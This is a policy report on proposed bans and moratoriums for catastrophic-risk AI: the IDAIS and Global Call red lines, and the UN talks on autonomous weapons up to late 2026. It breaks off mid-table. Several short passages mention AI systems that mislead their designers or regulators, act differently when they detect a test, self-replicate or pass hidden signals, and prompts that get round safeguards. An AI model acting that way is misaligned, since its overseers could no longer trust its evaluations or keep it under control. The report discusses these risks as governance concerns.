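# Enforceable hard limits on catastrophic-risk AI: bans and moratoriums on autonomous weapons, self-replicating systems and superintelligence

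## What is a hard limit on AI, and which limits are being proposed?

A hard limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that forbids a system, a capability or a use outright. Campaigners usually call it a red line. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, defines one as a specific prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Scientists, legislators and some governments want red lines against weapons that choose their own targets, AI that copies itself without permission, and superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks.

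Most AI policy sets risk-management duties rather than hard limits. Such a duty lets a developer go ahead, provided that it tests the system, reports incidents or takes other precautions. Under a hard limit, no test result would make the forbidden thing lawful. The 22 political leaders who backed a call for control of the most advanced models in September 2026 asked for risk-management duties, including mandatory testing before release, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The distinction is not always clear. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which would let a company go ahead if it adequately reduced the risk.

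A ban has no end date, while a moratorium lasts for a set time or until a stated condition is met. The French group Pause IA, which called a march through Paris for 14 November 2026, wants a moratorium. According to Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, it demands a halt to the development of the most advanced AI for as long as nobody can guarantee its safety, under a treaty with independent checks. How long the halt lasts would depend largely on who judges the guarantee, and it would amount to a ban if no developer could ever give one.

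Either kind of rule may be binding, meaning it creates a legal duty, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A voluntary pledge creates no such duty. On 9 November 2026, for example, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text supporting independent evaluations and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

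Verification is also separate from enforcement, and a country can have the first without the second. Verification is how others can tell whether a party is keeping a rule, and enforcement is what they do to stop, reverse or punish a violation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own. Almost every body there that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on its findings.

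### Models, weights, agents and compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. In training, computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run a copy of the model, which is why theft and self-copying are such major concerns in the proposals. Most proposals outside the military concern general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently and which other companies build into their own products.

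An AI agent is a model that can run programs, use websites and carry a task through many steps, sometimes with little supervision. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models defines a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

### What a limit restricts

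Proposed limits act on uses, behaviours, capabilities or inputs, and the choice largely settles when an enforcer can step in.

A limit on uses restricts what people may do with AI. For example, a ban on killing without human control forbids a commander to let software pick out and attack people on its own, even if the software is able to. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council observe that governments typically enforce such rules by penalizing violations after they happen. Even then, a violation can be hard to prove. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), experts at the Seventh Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, warned that an outsider can hardly tell whether a human weighs each strike or merely approves whatever the machine proposes.

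Self-copying is the usual example of a forbidden behaviour. A limit on behaviours applies to what the system does, no matter who asks for it, so most of the burden falls on the developer. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, uses surveillance to explain how this differs from a limit on uses. A limit on uses forbids a person to run mass surveillance with AI, while a limit on behaviours requires an AI agent to refuse if its owner tells it to track the neighbours. Because compliance depends on how the system is designed, a regulator can require a licence or a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given purpose.

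The same essay argues that developers probably cannot prove that today's language models will stay within a given limit, because the models' inner workings are too opaque and users keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards. It concludes that developers who cannot provide this proof should redesign their models, as a would-be nuclear plant operator would have to redesign the plant. Applied strictly, a behavioural limit with that burden of proof would seem to keep many current models off the market, which is a much larger demand than the words "AI must not copy itself" suggest.

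A limit on capabilities goes further and forbids any system that is able to do a certain thing, even if it never does it. Bans on superintelligence, such as those in several legislative bills, are limits of this kind. Because building the system already breaks the limit, an enforcer has to act during development, and penalties afterwards may achieve little. Enforcement therefore depends on measuring capabilities reliably. The Athens participants doubted that current methods are good enough, because some models act differently when they detect a test.

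The remaining option is to restrict an input, above all computing power. A government could forbid any training run above a certain number of operations. Operations can be counted, and the largest runs need data centres that are hard to hide, so a regulator could in principle intervene before a dangerous model exists. However, compute is only a proxy for dangerous capability. As developers find more efficient methods, the same capability needs fewer operations, so a fixed cap permits more capable models each year. The Athens group also raised this objection and concluded that such rules would have to keep changing.

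In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, existing prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times more often than what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Only 22 percent of the provisions they found, counting both prohibitions and other duties, are in binding law. Waiting for harm may be tolerable for a scam or a fake video, but it is poorly suited to the catastrophes that campaigners have in mind, which may leave nobody able to enforce the rules.

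Drafters do not always distinguish behaviours from capabilities, and negotiators would have to choose which to prohibit. The World Economic Forum piece says that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves, so a system breaks that rule by making a copy. The Global Call also lists self-replication among its "behaviours", but its example would prohibit developing systems *capable* of replicating without authorisation. A system could break that rule in a laboratory test without ever being used outside the laboratory.

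They would also have to decide how precise a line must be. Russell and his co-authors want a red line to prohibit behaviour that is well defined, measurable and almost universally regarded as a severe harm, and to hold across places and times. They say several popular candidates fail this test. Whether an answer counts as "advising" on weapons of mass destruction, for example, depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. The OECD essay similarly argues that copying involves identifiable actions and suits a technical definition, whereas "power seeking" could describe an agent that rents extra computers to finish a harmless job.

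### From Beijing to the Global Call

Both of those behaviours come from an earlier list. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings that Russell and three other computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, began in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines, which they set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

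- No AI system should have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The same goes for building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- None should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
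- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The last item protects the rest, since a system that can fool its examiners makes every other test worthless.

The scientists also outlined a way to enforce the list. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its domestic rules, which puts pressure on governments as well as companies. The statement was not binding. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm. The most recent dialogue, in London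 in 2026, had a narrower subject. Its signatories asked states to coordinate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, largely through stronger safeguards and better evaluation, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025, taking the idea from scientists to diplomats. The call urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley led the work. Their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*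 (2025), listed more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as supporters. By mid-2026 the totals had passed 300 and 90.

Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Several senior Chinese scientists who had backed the Beijing list also signed. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign at the launch.

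The call fixes no list of its own. The organisers offer examples and add that they endorse none in particular, because scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together. Their examples for uses are:

- handing nuclear launch decisions to AI
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI that passes itself off as human
- sexual abuse imagery of children and the manipulation of minors
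- persuasion of whole populations by systems better at it than human experts

Proposed limits on AI behaviour include limits on cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and any system that people could not shut down at once after losing control of it.

Leaving the list open probably made it easier for such a mixed group to sign. It also left governments with a deadline but no draft to work from.

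### Where the lists agree

The organisers have tried to fill the gap by holding six workshops in five countries over about six months from October 2025. They report that the same six areas came up independently each time. At one of them, the Athens Roundtable, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors and identified seven areas, counting manipulation and children's safety as a single area.

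| Area | IDAIS, Beijing 2024 | Global Call for AI Red Lines, examples | Campaign workshops | Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control, including self-copying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
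| Children's safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI control of critical infrastructure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Human rights and justice | No | In part | No | Yes |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last three columns have a common origin, because The Future Society both organised the Roundtable and helps to run the campaign, and people who attend a workshop on red lines tend to favour them already. The agreement also covers only the headings. Under "loss of control", the Athens participants discussed bans on models that update their own weights in real time, on models with access to the hardware that runs them, and on hidden signals between AI systems. The Future Society cautions that none of the specific lines had everyone's support. Some participants pointed out that companies already use AI to improve AI, so any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary.

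The experts broadly disagreed with the campaign's main demand about how to reach an agreement. They thought governments would avoid binding international constraints for now, and they preferred smaller steps: conditions in public purchasing, rules for particular sectors, and model laws that each country could adapt. Many added that red lines would remain symbolic without technical ways to verify compliance.

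### The end-of-2026 deadline

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, there is no international agreement on AI red lines, let alone an operational one with enforcement behind it. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would be late 2027, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such a framework need not prohibit anything. Two days earlier, countries had extended their separate talks on autonomous weapons to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

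The campaign also set a more modest goal for the end of 2026. Either states would start work on a General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing governments would open treaty talks through a joint ministerial statement. The September leaders' call comes closest to the second option, but the leaders only asked UN members to explore a new institution for standards and verification, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Transformer had predicted in 2025 that American opposition would keep the Global Call from changing much. A year later, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

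## What would a ban on autonomous weapons forbid?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The main proposals would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. Supporters of these proposals disagree most about whether states should ever be allowed to use autonomous weapons to target people.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on what an agreement might contain. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept the wording in a "rolling text" that he revised during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on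 LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), sets out a complete scheme in five short parts. It is not binding, and the experts left open whether any later agreement would be.

### Identify, select and engage

The December text describes an autonomous weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening during those steps. Identifying a target means recognising that something the sensors have picked up, such as a heat signature or a radar echo, matches what the weapon is meant to attack. Selecting means choosing that object for attack, and engaging means using force against it.

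The three verbs are joined by "and", so a weapon has to do all three to count. Some observers feared that putting "identify" back into the December version would narrow the definition, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). A state might argue that its drone does not identify anything, because an operator described the target beforehand. The chair, who had put the word back, therefore added a clause under which a weapon still counts when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. If an officer programs a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley, the drone still finds the tank and picks it out itself. Some of the observers thought the clause was too weak to settle the matter.

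The rest of the definition is broad. France's delegate read it as covering a weapon whose parts are in different places, such as a radar on one vehicle and a launcher on another. Despite the word "lethal" in the name, the definition includes weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. The United States wanted to add the words "with lethal force", and France replied that international humanitarian law has no definition of lethality. Both statements come from the machine-made transcript of 31 August 2026 on the page of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The weapon also doesn't need to use AI, since a fixed rule for matching radar echoes could be enough.

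### What the experts changed in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus during the night of 4 September. *ΟΗΕ* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, gives the agreed definition as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention. This is close to the December wording. On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A state therefore cannot take a weapon outside the definition by calling it defensive.

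The September wording also has an exception that the December text lacked. The definition does not cover a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. The chair gave the example of a particular formation they had identified. If they name only a category and the system chooses within it, the weapon is still covered. The definition would therefore cover a missile sent to look for tanks, but not one sent against four known tanks at a bridge. Türkiye had made its support for any redrafting conditional on keeping this exception in full.

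Most of the other late changes were deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final version also narrowed the legal standard from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which includes duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The narrower standard leaves out human rights law, which limits how police may use force.

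The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacture. Under the December version of that paragraph, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. He added that the subject could return in later negotiations.

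The definition depends on what a weapon can do, but the experts' prohibitions limit only how it is used. They would therefore allow a state to build and stockpile a weapon that it may never lawfully fire. The main check before use is each state's legal review of its own weapons.

### Two tiers

Nearly everyone who wants new rules supports a two-tier approach. The first tier is a hard limit that prohibits certain weapons or uses outright. The second lets states use all other autonomous weapons under conditions.

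The first tier of the December text forbids using autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also forbids using autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires, and directing attacks at civilians. These prohibitions closely follow existing law, which already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon.

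In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts the experts' prohibitions and proposes another that goes beyond existing law. It would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a match. The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

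Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people, along with any weapon that humans cannot meaningfully control. The Holy See made the strictest proposal during the August session, which would also ban autonomous weapons whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life. Existing law permits incidental loss if it is not excessive compared with the military gain, so this proposal would rule out many strikes that are lawful today.

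| Would the first tier forbid weapons that ... | Experts' text | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| have effects nobody can anticipate and limit? | Yes, as existing law requires | Yes | Yes, as uncontrollable weapons |
| humans cannot meaningfully control? | Not as a separate ban | Not as a separate ban | Yes |
| target people? | No | Yes | Yes |

The second tier reduces the uncertainty a commander faces when activating a weapon, since the commander may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. That uncertainty is greater for a weapon that patrols a town for two days than for one that runs for two minutes over open sea. The December text calls for limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. People must be able to switch it off in time, or it must be able to disable itself. It should not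 significantly change its own mission through machine learning while in use. The text also calls for a responsible chain of command to supervise the weapon and a human to assess the legal obligations.

Almost all of these conditions use the word "should". So do the provisions on legal reviews, testing and training, which some observers wanted to turn into obligations.

The December text would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. By July 2026 that restriction had gone from the draft, and the ICRC asked for its return. The ICRC wants to restrict the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their status does not change. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning, by contrast, may be a lawful target, but if it is carrying civilians by the afternoon, a weapon that still has the bus in its target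 profile will attack them.

### How much human control?

Hardly any delegation argues that humans should have no control over autonomous weapons, but delegations disagree about the purpose of human control. Two competing phrases reflect this disagreement.

Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". They argue that people should decide on the use of force even if a machine could be programmed to follow the law. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that the talks have focused so much on legal compliance that they risk playing down this broader principle.

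The December text instead calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of the weapons within the law. Control is thus a means to that end, and how much is needed depends on the circumstances. Ukraine's delegate took the same view at the August session, saying that judgement and control are not absolute and serve legal compliance. Türkiye wanted it on record that control may be indirect and that a weapon need not be under direct human control at every phase of its use. The United States also sought flexibility on human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

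The two standards would often lead to the same answer, but they differ when a state claims that it exercised control by programming the weapon carefully before launch. That may well satisfy the context-appropriate standard if the weapon's effects stay within the law. Under the campaigners' standard, it would still matter whether a person had understood and decided on the particular use of force. Neither phrase contains a threshold that an inspector could measure, and "meaningful" is at least as open to argument as "context-appropriate". The ICRC's ban on weapons triggered by people is easier to apply, because it depends mainly on the sensors and the target profile.

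### Four weapons put to the test

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to particular weapons. In the table, the experts' text has the September definition and its exception.

| Weapon | Experts' text | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Drone that finishes its attack alone after losing its link | Outside, if a human chose the specific target | The same | Probably the same |
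| Ship's automatic missile defence | Allowed with restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Allowed with restrictions, if humans keep meaningful control |
| Drone that hunts people by sensor profile | Forbidden only if it cannot comply with existing law | Forbidden | Forbidden |

None of the proposals applies to an ordinary piloted drone, because a human finds the target and decides to fire. If the drone also has an autonomous mode, the definition would seem to cover it, because the chair emphasizes capability. The exception would then exempt every attack in which the pilot picks the specific target.

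Drones often lose their link to the pilot in modern war because jamming is routine. Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a truck, an enemy jammer cuts the connection, and the drone follows the truck and hits it. The human identified and selected the target, and only the last step was autonomous. France's delegate said such partial autonomy falls outside the definition. But if the truck drives into a tunnel and the drone looks for another one, the drone is selecting the target itself. The same drone can therefore become an autonomous weapon mid-flight, perhaps because of a single software setting. Many armies will probably want to use the exception for partial autonomy, since Türkiye argued that weapons must keep some autonomy to complete their missions when communications fail.

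An automatic missile defence on a ship is clearly an autonomous weapon under the September reading, even though its purpose is defensive. Once the crew switches it on, it detects, selects and shoots down incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot. But none of the proposals would ban it, because missiles are military by nature, the area around a ship is limited, and the crew can turn the system off. The December text also left room to exclude "certain types of systems" later, which would suit governments that want such defences exempted altogether.

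The proposals differ mainly over drones that target people. Such a drone's target profile might be a human shape with the heat of a living body, or the outline of someone holding a rifle. Under the experts' text, a state could use the drone if it judged that the weapon would distinguish fighters from civilians and spare anyone wounded or surrendering. Each state would make that judgement about its own weapons, usually in a legal review that other countries never see. The ICRC does not expect these judgements to be right in practice and wants governments to ban all such weapons in advance.

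### What is known about use in current wars

Stop Killer Robots says that forces are now deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, but its August paper does not describe a specific attack. InfoCom mentions reports that Russia and Ukraine are testing fleets of autonomous drones, which is a weaker claim because a test need not involve an attack. The Straits Times refers to growing alarm about autonomous weapons in Sudan and the Middle East.

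Such reports rarely establish whether a human or a machine picked the target, which is what the definition depends on. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that public information does not always reveal how far humans were involved in individual attacks. Footage of a drone hitting a vehicle would look much the same whether a pilot had steered it to the end, had locked it onto the vehicle before the link failed, or had only told it to look for vehicles. It is therefore reasonable to believe that armies are using more autonomy in Ukraine, but not to estimate how many attacks hit a target chosen by a machine.

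Some of the best-known uses of military AI fall outside the definition. Journalists have reported that Israel's Lavender and The Gospel systems generated lists of people and selected targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) cautions against automatically equating these systems with autonomous weapons, because they help identify targets but do not carry out attacks. Stop Killer Robots also treats Israel's use of AI in Gaza and American use in Iran as part of the broader issue of military AI.

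A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow systems whose targets officers approve, even if the officers do little more than press a button. The December text calls for states to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only for autonomous weapons.

### The case for a ban and the replies

Supporters of a ban usually argue first that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. A commander has to judge before an attack whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, which is hard without knowing what the weapon will attack. AI can make this harder because its behaviour may be difficult to foresee or explain. Russia replies that existing law already applies in full. In the September transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions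 and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.

The Russian reply is correct but incomplete. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whatever weapon carries it out, but states are not all bound by the same rules. Türkiye, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that spells out many of the rules on protecting civilians and requires its parties to review new weapons. Türkiye reserved the right to apply the experts' text only to the extent of its own obligations. A treaty specific to autonomous weapons could bind its parties to the same rules and settle in advance what counts as too unpredictable. The experts' first tier would do much less to achieve either, because it refers back to existing law at nearly every point.

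Autonomous weapons also make it harder to hold someone accountable. If one kills a family, the programmer did not choose the target, the commander may not have foreseen the attack, and nobody can put the weapon on trial. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully responsible only for weapons that they meaningfully control. Britain's delegate answered that the human always remains the legal agent, and the December text keeps responsibility with states and individuals and requires them to investigate incidents. That settles who is answerable in principle, but it would still be hard to convict a commander who activated an approved weapon in good faith and could not have known what it would do. States could reduce this problem by strictly limiting the area and duration of a weapon's use, since a commander can foresee more of what a tightly confined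 weapon will do.

Other supporters say that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it never makes a mistake. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the autonomous targeting of people a moral red line. Sri Lanka's delegate spoke of "digital dehumanization", the reduction of a human being to data. The Holy See quoted Pope Leo XIV's view that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience and recognizing the other as a person.

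Opponents reply that the number of people killed matters most. Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. Industry representatives made a similar argument about AI's precision at a debate summarised in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, where technical experts warned of bias and system failures.

A machine does not panic or seek revenge, so some future weapon could plausibly kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers would. But the Russian delegate gave no figures, and so little is known about individual attacks that error rates in combat would be hard to compare fairly. Better data would not settle the dispute either, because people who object on principle to machines killing people can accept that a ban might lead to some additional deaths. Only people whose objection rests on the number of lives lost would have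 to drop it if the machines turned out to kill fewer civilians.

The need for speed is a better argument against a total ban than against the bans that have been proposed. Defenders of autonomy pointed out at the same forum that a crew facing dozens of missiles or drones cannot approve every shot. But such a crew is shooting at objects, which both the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would allow. Opponents of the proposed bans would need to show that armies must also attack *people* at machine speed, for instance when infantry storm a position behind a wave of drones. That is harder to show, although a country with few soldiers and a long border may find the argument persuasive.

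### Which of the dangers are catastrophic?

Unpredictable strikes, gaps in accountability and violations of dignity are serious wrongs, but they are not by themselves catastrophes on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Conventional weapons have long killed civilians in large numbers. An unpredictable weapon could contribute to a far larger disaster if it started or widened a war between nuclear powers, but most of the harm would come from the war itself.

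Autonomous weapons could let a few people carry out a mass killing, which is a more direct catastrophic risk. A massacre with rifles needs many people who are willing to shoot, and some may refuse. If each weapon finds its own victims, the number of attackers no longer limits the number of deaths. A small group with thousands of cheap drones might kill as many people as an army could, and might choose victims by age, sex or appearance. The attackers would need to obtain the drones in bulk, have software that recognises people reliably, and get past any defences.

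Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots call these technologies "potentially catastrophic" in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), but do not estimate how many people an attack might kill. Reports from current wars describe tests and deployments but no massacre of this kind. The danger is credible because it requires no scientific breakthrough, but its likelihood is unknown.

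The ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire, modify and misuse autonomous weapons built to target people, as has happened with other arms. The UN human rights office has raised similar concerns about criminal organisations. A ban could hinder terrorists, even though they do not obey treaties, if it kept states from stockpiling weapons that others could steal or buy, and from funding the software that makes them effective.

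That would take limits on development, production and transfer. The ICRC's proposed ban covers development as well as use, but in September the experts removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer from their text. Armenia's delegate regretted that the revised text did not address the risk of diversion. The African states, which favour negotiations, insisted that new rules must not constrain lawful development and acquisition for self-defence. The experts' current text is better suited to preventing a reckless strike by an army than a massacre by a small group.

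## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and most of them now want a treaty. There is still no treaty mainly because the convention's parties decide by consensus, and several military powers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, oppose binding rules. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two more years to write an agreement, but they did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

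### From informal meetings to an agreed text

The CCW is a framework treaty whose rules on specific weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols. Each state chooses which protocols to join. A treaty on autonomous weapons would normally become another protocol, which the parties can add at a review conference. They hold these conferences about every five years.

The talks began with three informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference then set up the Group of Governmental Experts. By the next review conference, in December 2021, the group had agreed on little more than general principles, such as continuing human responsibility for the weapons' use. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia, the United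 States and others opposed binding limits, and that the conference sent the subject back to the experts. A representative of Stop Killer Robots called the conference a dead end and wanted to continue the effort elsewhere.

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General Guterres and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new law on autonomous weapons. Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots (2023). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, confirmed in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) that he wanted negotiations finished by 2026, although some later news reports describe that year as his deadline for starting them.

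A month after the joint call, the CCW parties gave the experts a three-year mandate to "formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript of the chair reading it out. An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines, so the experts could draft rules while governments still disagreed about whether they would be binding.

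The group met formally for ten days in each of three years. Support for turning the chair's draft into a treaty grew over that time. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on that text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

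The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after the late deletions described above. The following week, according to a United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. In the same transcript, Brazil and the Red Cross regretted that the final text lacks the December 2025 draft's explicit prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

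The report asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide, again by consensus, what the group should do next. It did not recommend a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, at least one government, Türkiye, joined the consensus on the understanding that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one.

### The October vote

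Supporters of a treaty do much better at the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, an AFP report in Excélsior, names these countries and describes the vote as one of the Assembly itself, but a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews places it in the First Committee. Every member state has a seat on that committee, which deals with disarmament and sends its texts to the full Assembly for another vote.

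The committee or the full Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons four years in a row. The figures for the earlier years come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

| Vote | Main request | For | Against | Abstained |
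|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, 2025 | Finish the elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, 2026 | Negotiate an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support for the resolutions has hardly changed, although their demands have grown considerably. The opponents have changed. India voted against the 2023 text but was not among the five opponents in 2026. The United States neither opposed the 2023 text nor abstained on it, but now votes no. It had already objected to treaty negotiations in 2024. Human Rights Watch says that vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States, kept a negotiating mandate out of the 2024 resolution.

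The 163 states voted to negotiate, which is compatible with wanting mild rules. *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a HeadTopics repost of a report by the German site heise online, misreports this in its headline as 163 states wanting a ban. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, and news agencies put the number that pressed for binding rules in November at about 100.

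### What the Review Conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several competing proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The other proposals appear in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

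| Proposal | Task | Time | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Negotiate | One year | Yes |
| Conference president | Negotiate | Two years | Yes |
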